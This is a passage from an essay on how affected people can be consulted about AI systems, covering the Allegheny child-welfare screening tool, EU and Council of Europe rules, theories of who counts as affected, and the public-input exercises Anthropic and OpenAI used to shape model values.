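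The choice of what to measure can also exclude an awkward question before a study begins. *Assembling Accountability*, a report from the New York research institute Data & Society, compares impact assessments in fields ranging from the environment to privacy. It distinguishes impacts from the harms that people experience, such as unfairly losing the chance of a job. An impact is something that an assessor has defined and can measure, such as the difference between a hiring program's error rates for men and women.

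Measuring only errors can miss the harm a system does when it works as its makers intended. Data & Society calls this the specification dilemma and illustrates it with facial recognition. If the software misidentifies a man, the police may arrest the wrong person, and a test of accuracy would pick up that error. But people may also be afraid to go to a demonstration because the software identifies everyone correctly, and the test would miss that harm.

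Whoever defines the impacts decides which harms an assessment can find. A mining company has this power when it writes the terms of reference, as Bainton and Kung's interviews showed. Data & Society warns that technology companies have strong economic reasons to keep such decisions to themselves. It wants a broad range of people, such as community advocates and labour organisers, to help design the assessment, including who carries it out, what it measures, who can read the results and how people obtain redress.

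Some harms are hard to measure even when everyone agrees that they matter. Error rates are easy to obtain, but there is no standard way to count people who were too frightened to attend a protest. An official with a deadline may settle for error rates without meaning to hide other harms.

### The Allegheny child-welfare tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. After each call, staff decide whether to investigate the family, or "screen it in". Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that calculates a risk score from records the county already holds. The score is meant to inform the decision, which staff still make.

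Critics object that the tool may treat poverty as a sign of danger. Poor families rely more on public services, so the county has more records about them. A parent who pays a private clinic for drug treatment may not appear in the county's data.

The county has presented its process as a model of responsible AI, and it did more than many agencies would. It chose the developers through a competitive tender and obtained an outside ethics review. Evaluators later studied how the tool worked and what effect it had. The county wrote in published answers to common questions that community engagement "has been a priority" throughout. It had held six meetings, including three early ones with "key external stakeholders". Presenters at community meetings explained that the tool used only data the county already owned.

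The ethics reviewers found it hard to imagine an ethical argument against using the most accurate instrument available. They have a point, because missing a case of abuse can lead to a child's death, and a needless investigation can terrify a family.

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, studied the written record of such processes in 22 documents about three public systems, eight of them from Allegheny. For each document, they noted whose voice appeared, how officials described the public's contribution and what was missing. The "external stakeholders" in Allegheny were county staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no document in which families with records in the system appeared as participants.

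They also found that the evaluations dealt with accuracy and racial disparity, which are worth measuring. One independent study that Pandey and Saxena cite found that the algorithm alone produced a 20 per cent disparity between the rates at which Black and white children were screened in, and that workers' judgment reduced it to 9 per cent. But none of the evaluations examined whether the county should count signs of poverty as signs of risk. A tool could be equally accurate for every racial group and still send investigators mostly to poor families.

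Officials record the comments that fit their categories, so they include a question about data security but leave out a demand to scrap the tool. Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap". They attribute it to the way institutions keep records and think it can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

Pandey and Saxena have better evidence of what officials wrote down than of what happened at the six meetings, and parents may have spoken at some of them without anyone noting it. They also intended to include a document produced by the community in each case, but they list none for Allegheny. They rely instead on a 2019 study by other researchers for families' views. In that study, affected families objected to treating poverty as a fault in the parents. Rhema Vaithianathan co-wrote the study and was also the lead author of the report on developing the Allegheny model. Someone central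 to the project therefore knew of the objection, which makes its absence from the official evaluations harder to excuse.

On Pandey and Saxena's reading, the official record contains no answer, though the county might have had a good one. It could have argued that poverty makes it harder to care for a child and that an investigation can lead to help. Or it could have removed the data most closely tied to poverty and accepted less accurate predictions. Families might have disagreed about which was better.

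This looks more like tokenism than capture. Outsiders reviewed the tool, and the county published a good deal about it. But the meetings came too late to influence the main decision, whether to have such a tool at all, because the county had already asked for bids to build "decision support tools" in 2014.

Pandey and Saxena's other two cases concern police surveillance. Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. Residents testified against it in 2020, but the council voted to extend the contract. In Oakland, California, the council cannot approve new surveillance technology until it has considered a citizens' commission's recommendation and decided that the benefits outweigh the costs. That gives the public a stronger position than anyone had in Allegheny. Even so, a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's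 office of withholding documents from the commission, whose nine volunteers had no full-time staff to pursue the documents.

### Does the law require anyone to consult?

The European Union's AI Act will make rights assessments, which were previously voluntary for companies, mandatory for some organisations. Under Article 27, certain deployers (organisations that use an AI system) must assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a system that the Act classes as high-risk. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

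The deployer must describe how it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect and what harm they may suffer. It must also explain who will supervise the system and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then reports the results to a regulator.

Article 27 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, and the date for these uses now appears to be 2 December 2027.

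Article 27 of the EU AI Act does not mention consulting affected people. A recital, which explains the law but creates no duty, suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations where appropriate. The European Parliament's 2023 draft would have required all but the smaller deployers to involve representatives of affected people as far as possible and to give them six weeks to respond, but the final law left this out. Although Article 27 is binding, it is therefore weaker on consultation than the voluntary UN principles, which call for "meaningful consultation".

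Article 27 would also do little about the cases above. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions about public benefits but does not mention child-welfare screening or the ranking of social media posts. The duty also falls on deployers, so a welfare office that used a chatbot to decide claims would have to carry out an assessment, but the company that trained the underlying model would not.

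In November 2024, the Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. HUDERIA gives affected people a much larger role than Article 27 does, since engaging with them and other stakeholders is one of its four main parts. The others are analysing the context, assessing the risks and planning how to reduce them.

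But HUDERIA is guidance that no government or company has to use. The Council's treaty on AI does bind the states that ratify it. They must have measures for managing AI's risks that take into account, "where appropriate", the views of people whose rights are at stake, which leaves each state considerable room to decide when to consider them. An agency that followed HUDERIA closely would have to talk to the people its system affects, but it could complete the assessment Article 27 demands without meeting any of them.

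## Who is affected by a general-purpose AI system, and who decides when they disagree?

An organisation has to find the people its AI system affects before it can consult them. For a mine, a map is a good start. The people around the Panguna mine had clans, churches and landowner associations that could provide members for a committee. A general-purpose model is trained by one company and used by many others for different tasks, so the people it affects may not live near each other, have leaders in common or know that it has affected them.

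Many people affected by a general-purpose AI system never use it. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to pick the most reliable of twelve applicants for a flat. The eleven he turns down don't know that a model was involved, so they can't complain about it and have no reason to look for one another. This is the main weakness in comparing AI developers with mining companies, because the communities that changed the outcome at a mine mostly consisted of people who knew each other and could see what was happening to them.

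Mining companies have missed affected people too. When the Marlin mine's owner submitted its impact study, nobody had established who used the water below the waste dam. The assessors of the Bisha mine never heard from workers who had fled Eritrea. But an assessor who wanted to find those people would have known where to start looking.

### What living nearby stands for

In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, Goodin asks why democracies give votes to people who live near one another. He answers that neighbours used to have the most frequent, wide-ranging, deep and certain dealings with each other. Those features were what mattered morally, and location was only a convenient sign of them.

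People who live beside a mine usually breathe its dust every day, and the mine affects their water, land and jobs. Most people are less deeply affected by a chatbot, even if they use it often, but for some, an answer may decide whether they claim a benefit or see a doctor. An assessor could therefore look for the uses where a model's mistakes do serious damage, and then for the people those mistakes harm. A welfare office has a list of the claims it refused, but the company that trained the model does not.

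Identifying the people affected by a system does not make them a group. According to *Experimental Publics*, the philosopher John Dewey thought democracy's main difficulty was how a "scattered, mobile and manifold public" could recognise itself and express its interests. In *AI and Democratic Publics*, Farrell and Han draw on Dewey to distinguish people who merely share a problem, such as the landlord's rejected applicants, from people who have noticed it and begun to act together.

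Farrell and Han give an example of a group that did form, around the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, then had to make room for patients and donor families. They took a decade to reach a compromise that most could accept. The case shows that people can negotiate over an algorithm even when lives depend on it. But kidney patients know they are on a waiting list and what it is for, which makes them much easier to organise than the users of a chatbot.

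In *RelAItionship Building* (2025), Kim, Balloli and colleagues examined 37 AI projects that tried to involve affected people, and report that researchers still struggle to recruit them. Bondre warns that educated and technically confident people are the easiest to reach and end up representing everyone else.

### Is there a ceiling on participation?

Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than recruitment. A foundation model is a base model that other organisations adapt to their own purposes. The researchers reviewed several ways of getting outside input into these models, including preference ratings, publicly written rules and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They placed each method on a four-level scale, from consulting people, to including them, to collaborating with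 them, to letting them own the process. Most methods reached only the first two levels, where outsiders supplied information and the developer decided what to do with it.

Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and attribute it partly to corporate control. Developers answer to shareholders, have stressed that they are not liable for what others do with their products, and risk public criticism if they set up a community board.

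The other reason is that the model is meant for almost any use, while people's expertise is in particular situations. A high-school teacher might have to say whether it matters more for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions, but she could say far more about the risks of putting a tutoring program in her own classroom.

The second reason is stronger, since law or public pressure could change a company's incentives, as they probably did at Rio Tinto. But it does not show that affected people can never shape a general model. The review found that developers had not shared power in a selection of existing projects, which does not prove that they could not. Some groups also have specific demands that apply everywhere. Deaf people, for example, might object to answers that treat deafness as a defect, whether a school or a hospital is using the model.

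Young, Ehsan and colleagues (2024), in *Participation versus scale*, are more hopeful. They describe three conflicts between commercial AI and community work:

- Companies centralise development, while participatory projects spread it out.
- Companies prefer publics they can calculate, such as a demographic sample, while communities decide for themselves who belongs.
- Companies want public input because it is useful to them, while the participatory tradition also values it for its own sake.

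Young and colleagues consider these conflicts "not irresolvable but contingent". Companies invested heavily to make AI work in many settings, and participation would need its own infrastructure. Meg Young co-wrote both papers, and they are easier to reconcile than the words "ceiling" and "contingent" suggest. Money could pay for a hundred local groups, but it would not help the teacher answer an abstract question about every possible use.

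### Organising people by field

Suresh and colleagues therefore propose adding layers between the developer and the public. Each field, such as health care or journalism, would have a "subfloor" above the foundation. Charities, unions, local governments or advocacy groups would own the subfloor, which would include shared data, tests, rules and ways to complain. The "surface" above it would be a particular tool in a particular place, where local people could decide how to use the tool or whether to have it at all.

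One example is software that listens to a medical appointment and writes the doctor's notes. A single clinic may have too few recordings to tell whether the software misinterprets some patients' speech. In the subfloor, patient organisations from several communities would pool recordings of different accents and dialects, and name the dangers they wanted checked, such as errors in the care of Black mothers. A hospital's patients and staff could then use the results when discussing whether to use the software in appointments.

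The subfloor could also pressure the developer. A journalist who objects to a company training its model on her articles has little leverage alone, but a media union could negotiate a licence for thousands of writers. Similarly, people with separate grievances at Panguna dealt with Rio Tinto together through a committee.

The cases are hypothetical, although Suresh and colleagues discussed each with someone from the field. They also acknowledge serious problems. Somebody has to decide where one field ends and another begins. A claimant's question about sick pay, for example, could belong to health, employment or welfare. A very large subfloor might concentrate power again, and a company could use a friendly one for show. With three layers, each organisation can blame another for a harmful answer. Gathering data and attending meetings would also fall to people who may already have too little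 time.

Another gap is that many people put their questions directly to a general chatbot. Someone who asks a chatbot about her benefits is not using a welfare office's system, so no local group has checked the answer. A subfloor could write tests for such conversations, but only the developer could change the model. Organising by field is the best available way to find affected people and ask them questions they can answer, but it cannot replace influence over the developer.

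### Does everyone affected deserve a vote?

Philosophers usually start from the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim of Roman law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." The principle's appeal is clear in the case of a mine. If a company is going to fill a valley with waste, the people who live there seem to have a better claim to a say than shareholders in London.

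Nobody can list the people affected until the decision is made. An AI developer might be choosing whether its engineers should improve the model's Somali or its knowledge of tax law. Somali speakers would benefit from the first and taxpayers from the second, so both groups have a stake in the decision whichever option is chosen. But the engineers could have worked on many other things, and the people who would have benefited from those have a stake too.

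Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, recounts Goodin's 2007 conclusion that the all-affected principle, followed consistently, would let "virtually everyone" vote on almost any decision, wherever it is made. Goodin accepts this as the ideal, though many people would take it as proof that the principle is absurd. He admits that it is impractical and suggests looking for the nearest workable arrangement.

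Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, offers some support by separating an ideal from a method for making decisions. An ideal can be sound even if nobody could use it to make decisions, because people can still judge their existing methods by it. Lagerspetz replies that this ideal gives too little guidance. If a vote of all humanity is impossible, it doesn't follow that a national vote is the next best thing, or that a local one is worse. On Goodin's reading, the principle doesn't draw any boundaries, which is what people wanted it for.

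One way to narrow the group of affected people is to count only the most important effects. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), limits the all-affected principle to essential interests in developing oneself and governing one's own life. An AI system's wrong answer about somebody's income would then count, unlike a dull recipe. People would still disagree about borderline cases, but the group would be much smaller than all of humanity.

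Including too many people can also do harm. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that matters to 1,000 people but on which a million others can also vote. Goodin had argued that the million would do no damage, because people with no interest in the outcome would vote at random and their votes would cancel out. Lagerspetz answers that real people vote on trivial interests and old prejudices, so the million could decide the outcome for the 1,000 on those grounds.

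A sample that represents the whole public consists mostly of people whom a given rule barely affects, and AI developers should take this seriously. If one adult in 200 had no fixed address, a representative sample of 1,000 adults would include about five such people. The online voting tool Polis can look for statements that different opinion groups support, but it is unlikely to identify five people as a separate group.

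The all-affected principle is therefore a poor rule for deciding whom to include. Fung and Gray describe a more modest use for it, as a warning that something may be wrong when a decision damages people's important interests and they have no influence over it. An AI developer could apply that test without first deciding who belongs to the public.

### What affected people know, and what they don't

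A second argument for giving affected people a say is that they know things experts don't. Dewey thought that experts who never hear what people need will end up governing for the few. Someone who has slept in a car knows which papers she can and can't produce, which a programmer with a permanent address may never think to ask about. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* reports that the organisation's trials of community-based AI assessments exposed flawed assumptions and helped to anticipate failures. Data & Society was judging its own method, but the finding fits what happened at mines, where residents knew which river crossings were dangerous.

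Affected people can also be mistaken, especially about causes. The drinking water near Panguna was mostly safer than residents had feared. A claimant knows that an AI assistant turned her away, but she can't tell whether the model, the office's instructions or the law was at fault.

The journalist Walter Lippmann doubted that ordinary citizens could inform themselves about everything a modern government does. Dewey replied that citizens need not investigate for themselves, as long as they can judge what the results mean for them. The Panguna assessment comes close to this arrangement, because residents' lawyers helped set the questions and scientists tested the water.

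The argument from knowledge gives a developer a reason to listen to affected people but not to share power with them. If the company could learn the same things from its records of conversations, it would no longer need to ask anyone.

### When does a developer need people's agreement?

The argument from legitimacy applies whether or not affected people are well informed. In *Position*, a paper that proposes a "Right to AI", Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue that AI now influences access to loans, university places and political information, so those who live with its effects should help govern it. They add that the data behind these systems comes from the public, and that participation alone does not empower anyone.

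An obvious reply is that a company is not a government. Fung and Gray cite the philosopher Anna Stilz's point that churches, universities and corporations can legitimately run themselves without being democracies. Someone who dislikes how a chatbot talks can switch to another, just as she can change newspapers.

This reply works for people who can leave, but not for the tenant whose landlord used the chatbot or the claimant whose welfare office offers no other way to apply. The claimant has the stronger case because the office has legal authority over her. Lagerspetz distinguishes the all-affected principle from the idea that people subject to a government's authority should have a share in its decisions. On either view, a public body that uses an AI system in its decisions owes people a say. A developer's duty to someone who freely chose its product is weaker, though it grows as the alternatives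 disappear.

A decision is not right just because affected people want it. Lagerspetz gives the example of a religious fundamentalist who feels harmed by the thought that his neighbours may be gay. Suppose most residents of a town want their library's chatbot to refuse teenagers' questions about homosexuality. They live with the system and may be sincerely upset by its answers, but a gay teenager who needs health advice has more to lose. Counting the residents' distress as an equal stake would let them use participation to control someone else's life.

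### Rights before votes

Human rights assessment deals with this problem by treating rights as a minimum. A majority may decide many things about a mine or a chatbot, but its approval does not make it acceptable to poison a family's well or deny someone a benefit because of her ethnicity. Stilz criticises the all-affected principle on similar grounds. A small Indigenous people such as the Navajo can have full voting rights in a large country and still have too few votes to protect itself.

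Under Principle 24 of the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), a company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe, or with those that would become impossible to repair if it delayed. Assessors rank harms by how grave, widespread and hard to repair they are, so people don't need majority support to have the harms they face considered.

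Rights leave many questions open, such as how formal a chatbot should be or which of two accurate explanations it should give first. A vote is a reasonable way to decide such questions when the losing side gives up little.

### The benefits assistant

Suppose a welfare office's website has an assistant that tells people whether they can claim a benefit. If someone lacks a document, such as proof of address, the assistant treats that person as ineligible instead of asking what else they could provide. Of the first 1,000 users, 950 finish five minutes sooner because the assistant asks fewer questions. The other 50 have no fixed address. They were entitled to the benefit, but each loses three months' income because of the assistant's mistake.

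If everyone votes for their own convenience, the shortcut wins by 950 to 50. People who didn't know which group they would be in should vote against it. If the benefit is $800 a month and an hour of a user's time is worth $15, each of them would face a 5 per cent chance of losing $2,400, an expected loss of $120, to save time worth $1.25. Some of the 950 might also vote against the shortcut out of concern for the 50, if anyone told them what it did. A majority vote is most dangerous when the majority know they are safe and hear nothing from those who aren't.

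Another remedy is to give people with more at stake more votes. Angell and Huseby discuss several ways of doing this in *The All Affected Principle*. One is to weight each vote by how much the decision affects the voter, in which case the 50 would win by about 100 to 1. Another gives everyone the same total number of points to divide among many decisions. If the 950 each used one point on this question, the 50 could outvote them by using 20 each, but only if they knew beforehand to save points for it.

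Weighting votes by stake also stops protecting the 50 once the system reaches enough people, because it amounts to adding up gains and losses. If the assistant reached 100,000 people and still harmed only 50, the time it saved would be worth about $125,000, while the lost income would still be $120,000, so the weighted vote would favour the shortcut.

A severity ranking comes out the same at both sizes. Losing three months' income can mean hunger or eviction, and social security is an internationally recognised right. A slightly longer conversation violates nobody's rights, so the lost minutes are not ranked, however many people lose them. This matters a great deal for a general-purpose model, which may have so many users that their small conveniences, added together, could outweigh almost any injury to a few people.

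The office may not have to choose. It could add one question asking whether the person has a fixed address, which the other 950 could answer in a few seconds. People who have claimed without an address would be good judges of what to ask next.

### Where severity still needs judgment

The example is easy because only one side suffers a serious harm. Suppose instead that the office fixes the mistake by having staff check every incomplete claim, which delays payment to 2,000 other people by two weeks. The delays add up to about 1,000 months of waiting, compared with 150 months of lost income for the 50. The delay affects far more people, but each of the 50 suffers a graver loss. The three tests of severity don't specify how to weigh one against another. According to Zoen's *Who is in charge?*, practitioners have not agreed on whether a few big impacts are worse than many small ones, and such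 choices are political, not merely technical.

People may disagree just as much about whether a harm can be repaired. If the office repaid the 50 in full, an official might call the harm reversible, but someone who lost her place in a hostel during those three months would not. Two people with the same recorded loss can also suffer very differently, depending on whether they have savings or relatives who can help.

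Assessors must also decide what counts as a wrongful refusal. If the law requires proof of address, the assistant gave accurate advice and the injustice is in the law. Relaxing the check might let some ineligible people claim, and officials may say that this takes money from others in need. Ranking harms by severity doesn't resolve these disagreements, but it does rule out the argument that the shortcut must be acceptable because most users like it.

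The people who bear the harms should therefore help to judge them, as the Danish Institute for Human Rights recommends for mines and other projects, but they don't need the final word on every point. A claimant can explain what three months without money does to her, but she has no special authority over how to weigh that against the delay to 2,000 strangers. The office needs a procedure for hearing both groups, giving reasons for its decision, and allowing an appeal to someone who doesn't work for it.

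### Who may speak for the fifty?

The 50 people without an address are not a community in the ordinary sense. One may be sleeping rough, another staying on friends' sofas, and a third escaping a violent husband. Accepting a letter from a shelter would help only those who use shelters. The woman who left her husband may care more about keeping her whereabouts out of a database than about getting a quick answer. A single "homeless representative" could easily overlook her, much as a mining company that deals only with village elders can miss what women know about water.

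Projects often consult proxies instead of the people affected. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, interviewed 12 researchers and found that projects short of time or money did this, using both human and algorithmic proxies. A housing charity is a sensible proxy for some purposes, because its staff have seen hundreds of cases and can explain a pattern that no single claimant could see. But the charity may depend on the welfare office for funding, and its clients did not elect it. An algorithmic proxy, such as a model that predicts what homeless people would say, has no experience of homelessness and is accountable to no one.

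Lagerspetz argues that representation counts as participation only when the people represented can authorise whoever speaks for them. Someone who speaks without that authorisation may improve a decision by drawing attention to people's interests, but should not claim to have exercised those people's rights. Many Subanon thought that the elders who consented to the Canatuan mine had no authority to speak for them.

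The authority someone needs to speak for others should depend on what she is doing. A charity worker who reports that the assistant is turning away eligible people needs only to be right, and the office should investigate even if most of her clients have never complained. She needs a mandate from her clients to agree on their behalf to a rule that will leave some of them without money, and even that would not entitle her to waive the rights of those who objected. The office could pay several people with different experiences of homelessness to advise it, let them choose their own spokesperson, and publish their disagreements alongside the majority's recommendation.

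## What happens when developers ask the public which values a model should have?

AI developers have rarely sought out people like the 50 claimants without an address. When they want outside views on a model's values, they usually recruit about a thousand members of the public and ask them to propose rules or compare sample answers. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this, and each then changed a few lines of the rules for models it released. At both companies, staff chose the questions and decided which answers to act on.

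### How 1,002 Americans drafted a constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited Americans to write principles for a chatbot (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). Anthropic already trained its Claude models with a method called Constitutional AI, in which the model writes two answers to a prompt and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle in a written constitution. Further training then makes answers like the chosen one more likely. The principles are in plain English, so people with no technical knowledge can propose them.

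A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. The participants used a modified version of Polis, an online tool where people vote on one another's short statements by choosing agree, disagree or pass. After about 30 votes, they could add their own statements, such as "AI should be respectful". They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

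### Scoring a statement by group

Polis places people who vote alike close together on a map, then splits the map into groups. In this exercise it found two groups. The team ranked the statements by "group-aware consensus", which multiplies each group's estimated chance of agreeing with a statement.

Polis estimates the chance that a group agrees with a statement as (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2). The added numbers stop a statement with very few votes from getting an extreme score. For example, a statement with a single vote, in favour, scores two-thirds rather than 100 per cent.

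Suppose 100 people in group A and 50 in group B vote on two statements:

| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Share of all votes | Group-aware score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 80 of 100 | 30 of 50 | 73% | 0.47 |
| Statement 2 | 98 of 100 | 14 of 50 | 75% | 0.28 |

Statement 2 wins a simple count by two votes. But its group-aware score is 99/102 × 15/52, or 0.28, because few people in group B agree with it. Statement 1 scores higher, at 81/102 × 31/52, or 0.47.

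Neither statement would have scored high enough to be included in Anthropic's public constitution, where the lowest score of any included statement was 0.723. To reach that score, a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85 per cent of each group to agree with it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this is a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants choose govern everyone. The objection is too harsh about the two opinion groups, since either could keep a statement out, but it is right about people who are too few to form a group. The average statement that survived moderation received at most about 139 votes, so if five of the 1,002 participants had no fixed address, together they would have cast fewer than one vote per statement on average.

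Such a high bar also removes the hardest questions, because it excludes the statements that divided participants. Most participants agreed about most statements, and the remaining ones instructed the model to be honest, clear and unbiased, without specifying what to do when those aims conflict. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

### What the staff decided

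Huang and colleagues list the choices they made, which few mining consultants have done. They screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But a large minority had not, and AI can still affect them, for example when a landlord's chatbot rejects their rental application. The team also could not balance the sample by race, because the survey company's tools did not track it.

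To show participants what a useful statement looked like, the team wrote 21 examples, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. It then cut the collection to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything it considered irrelevant. Staff rejected one statement, that the AI should report illegal activity, as irrelevant because the model had no way to report anything. That was a sensible technical reason in 2023, but a chatbot with access to email can report its user to the police, and whether it should is a question about values.

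Staff also chose the cut-off score. The team counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's standard constitution, then accepted public statements, starting with the highest-scoring, until it had 95. It wanted the two documents to be similar in length so that training would work equally well with both. A longer list would have included more contested ideas.

Finally, staff merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to choose one answer over another. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This rewording can weaken a rule, because a demand that the AI never do something may become an instruction to choose the answer that does it less.

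The team's choices do not appear to have been made to get a convenient result. Several people made the merging decisions separately and then settled their differences. The team also published the anonymised votes and the code, so a critic could draw up a different constitution from the same material. Residents near the Marlin mine in Guatemala, by contrast, could read the consultants' conclusions but could not reanalyse the interviews.

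### Did the public's principles change the model?

The team trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, keeping everything else the same. This makes the public's influence on the model easier to prove than a community's influence on a mine, because the standard model shows what the developer would have produced alone.

The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public one put more weight on objectivity, and on being easy to understand and accessible to disabled people. More of its principles described good behaviour than warned against bad behaviour.

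The two models were about equally capable. The public model scored 72.3 per cent on a general knowledge test, and the standard model scored 72.4 per cent. On a school mathematics test, they scored 85.6 and 85.2 per cent respectively. The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test of social stereotypes, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. Human raters found the two about equally helpful. The standard model appears to have scored 22 points higher on harmlessness, which on the usual scale means winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. However, the paper labels this score inconsistently, so the order may be reversed.

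When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the standard model declined to answer, while the public model explained why scientists think it was real. But the public model more often declined to give opinions on politics. As a result, its answers resembled the views of every American political group slightly less than the standard model's did, even though it was based on input from a representative sample of Americans. People may not want a chatbot to share their politics, so resemblance to public opinion is a poor measure of whether a model follows the public's wishes.

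The evidence is weaker on whether the model followed particular principles. Huang and colleagues did not measure this directly, and according to *C3AI* (2025), nobody had yet investigated it. The disability result fits the accessibility principle, but the experiment compared whole constitutions, so it cannot show which sentence caused the result.

The participants therefore had real influence over a research model but much less over the product. In March 2024, Anthropic reported in the model card for Claude 3 that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this exercise. Many consultations at mines never achieved a documented change like this. But it was only one principle out of dozens, and nothing obliged Anthropic to adopt it. Disabled people outside the United States, and Americans who disliked the other principles, had no way to ask for further changes.

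### OpenAI pays for new methods

In May 2023, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered outside teams ten grants of $100,000 to test ways of deciding democratically which rules AI should follow, "within the bounds defined by the law". Nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs* lists the winning projects, including one on building policy from individual cases, as judges do, and another on reaching underserved populations.

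Rappler reported that 85 per cent of one team's participants supported a clause saying that AI policy should be "expanded on and updated regularly". Few people seem likely to oppose such a clause. The team also found that taking part made people more confident that the public could help guide AI. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether their advice was good.

No decision about an OpenAI model depended on what these participants concluded, so the programme would count as tokenism if judged as a way of choosing a model's values. But OpenAI had presented it as a set of experiments, and it is fairer to judge it by the company's next step. OpenAI formed a "Collective Alignment" team to build on the prototypes.

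### The public reviews the Model Spec

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in a long document called the Model Spec. In February 2025, the company reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some of its revisions. That August, it gave a much fuller account of a larger effort in *Collective alignment* (2025).

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. They had to read English but could explain their views in their own language. Each person looked at between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and gave reasons. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec. It chose the prompts and used its own models to write the answers.

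To find out whether people agreed with the Model Spec, the company had an AI model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the document. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Some of the 80 per cent agreement may reflect what the model had already learned about people's preferences, rather than public support for what the Model Spec prescribes. OpenAI had already trained the model on data about human preferences, and acknowledges that this probably affected how the model interpreted the rules.

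OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. In one method, an AI model drafted new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read people's comments and drafted changes. The researcher noticed that participants wanted the model to recognise indirect hints of suicide, a preference the automated method missed. Company reviewers made the final decision.

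A summary of the results in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) describes what happened to three proposals:

- **Adopted:** a clarification that the model may write persuasive political material for a broad audience, whatever the topic, party or politician.
- **Refused:** more political content tailored to particular people. Many participants wanted this, but OpenAI thought the risk of mass individual targeting too great.
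- **Deferred:** erotica for consenting adults. Many participants supported it, and OpenAI said that it needed more research and product work first.

The Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October contains the new political wording and keeps both restrictions. It also has an example in which the model criticises "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people, and a passage on indirect expressions of suicidal intent. The example and the passage fit what participants said, so the study may have led to them as well.

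The political clarification shows that participants had real influence, since the wording is available from before and after the change and a published study connects the two versions. But the change was small and spelled out a permission the Model Spec already gave. OpenAI explains this by distinguishing clarifications from changes of principle, and says it is less likely to accept changes to its highest-ranking rules. Participants had the most success when they wanted roughly what the company already wanted. OpenAI had also been considering a "grown-up mode" since users asked for one in 2024, so a later decision to allow erotica would owe little to this study.

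OpenAI had a good argument for refusing tailored political content. In an example from the October Model Spec, a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model gives him general arguments instead of ones tailored to him, because otherwise anyone could get targeted arguments by posing as the person they wanted to manipulate. A company that followed every survey recommendation would be careless with everyone it had not surveyed.

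But the participants never had a chance to consider that argument. They judged single answers, and OpenAI acknowledges that it did not ask them to weigh wider social effects such as political targeting at scale. Yet it set their preference aside partly because of those effects. Residents at Marlin similarly discussed a mine without knowing whether its waste would become acidic. OpenAI could have explained the danger to a few hundred participants and asked again. Some might have changed their minds, and the company would have had better grounds for overruling the rest.

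The company also did not show participants its final proposals to check that it had understood them. It did publish the data and its reasons for saying no, which is more than Montana gave the people who attended its meetings in Guatemala. Mushkani and colleagues call this arrangement "private organization-led", meaning that the company takes some feedback into a process it owns and decides how much influence people have.

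### Criteria written by a crowd

In January 2026 OpenAI researchers released the criteria by which the same participants thought a model's answers should be judged (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). For each prompt, participants had rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could write and rate their own. After removing unclear or irrelevant entries, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

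They produced two versions. The full one keeps criteria that contradict each other. It weights each criterion by its average rating times the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion that only one person rated can still have a high weight. If 16 people give a criterion an average of 5, its weight is 5 × 2, or 10. A criterion rated 9 by its author and by no one else has a weight of 9. The short version keeps at most four highly rated criteria for each prompt and drops any that conflict. Hitzig and colleagues say this version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

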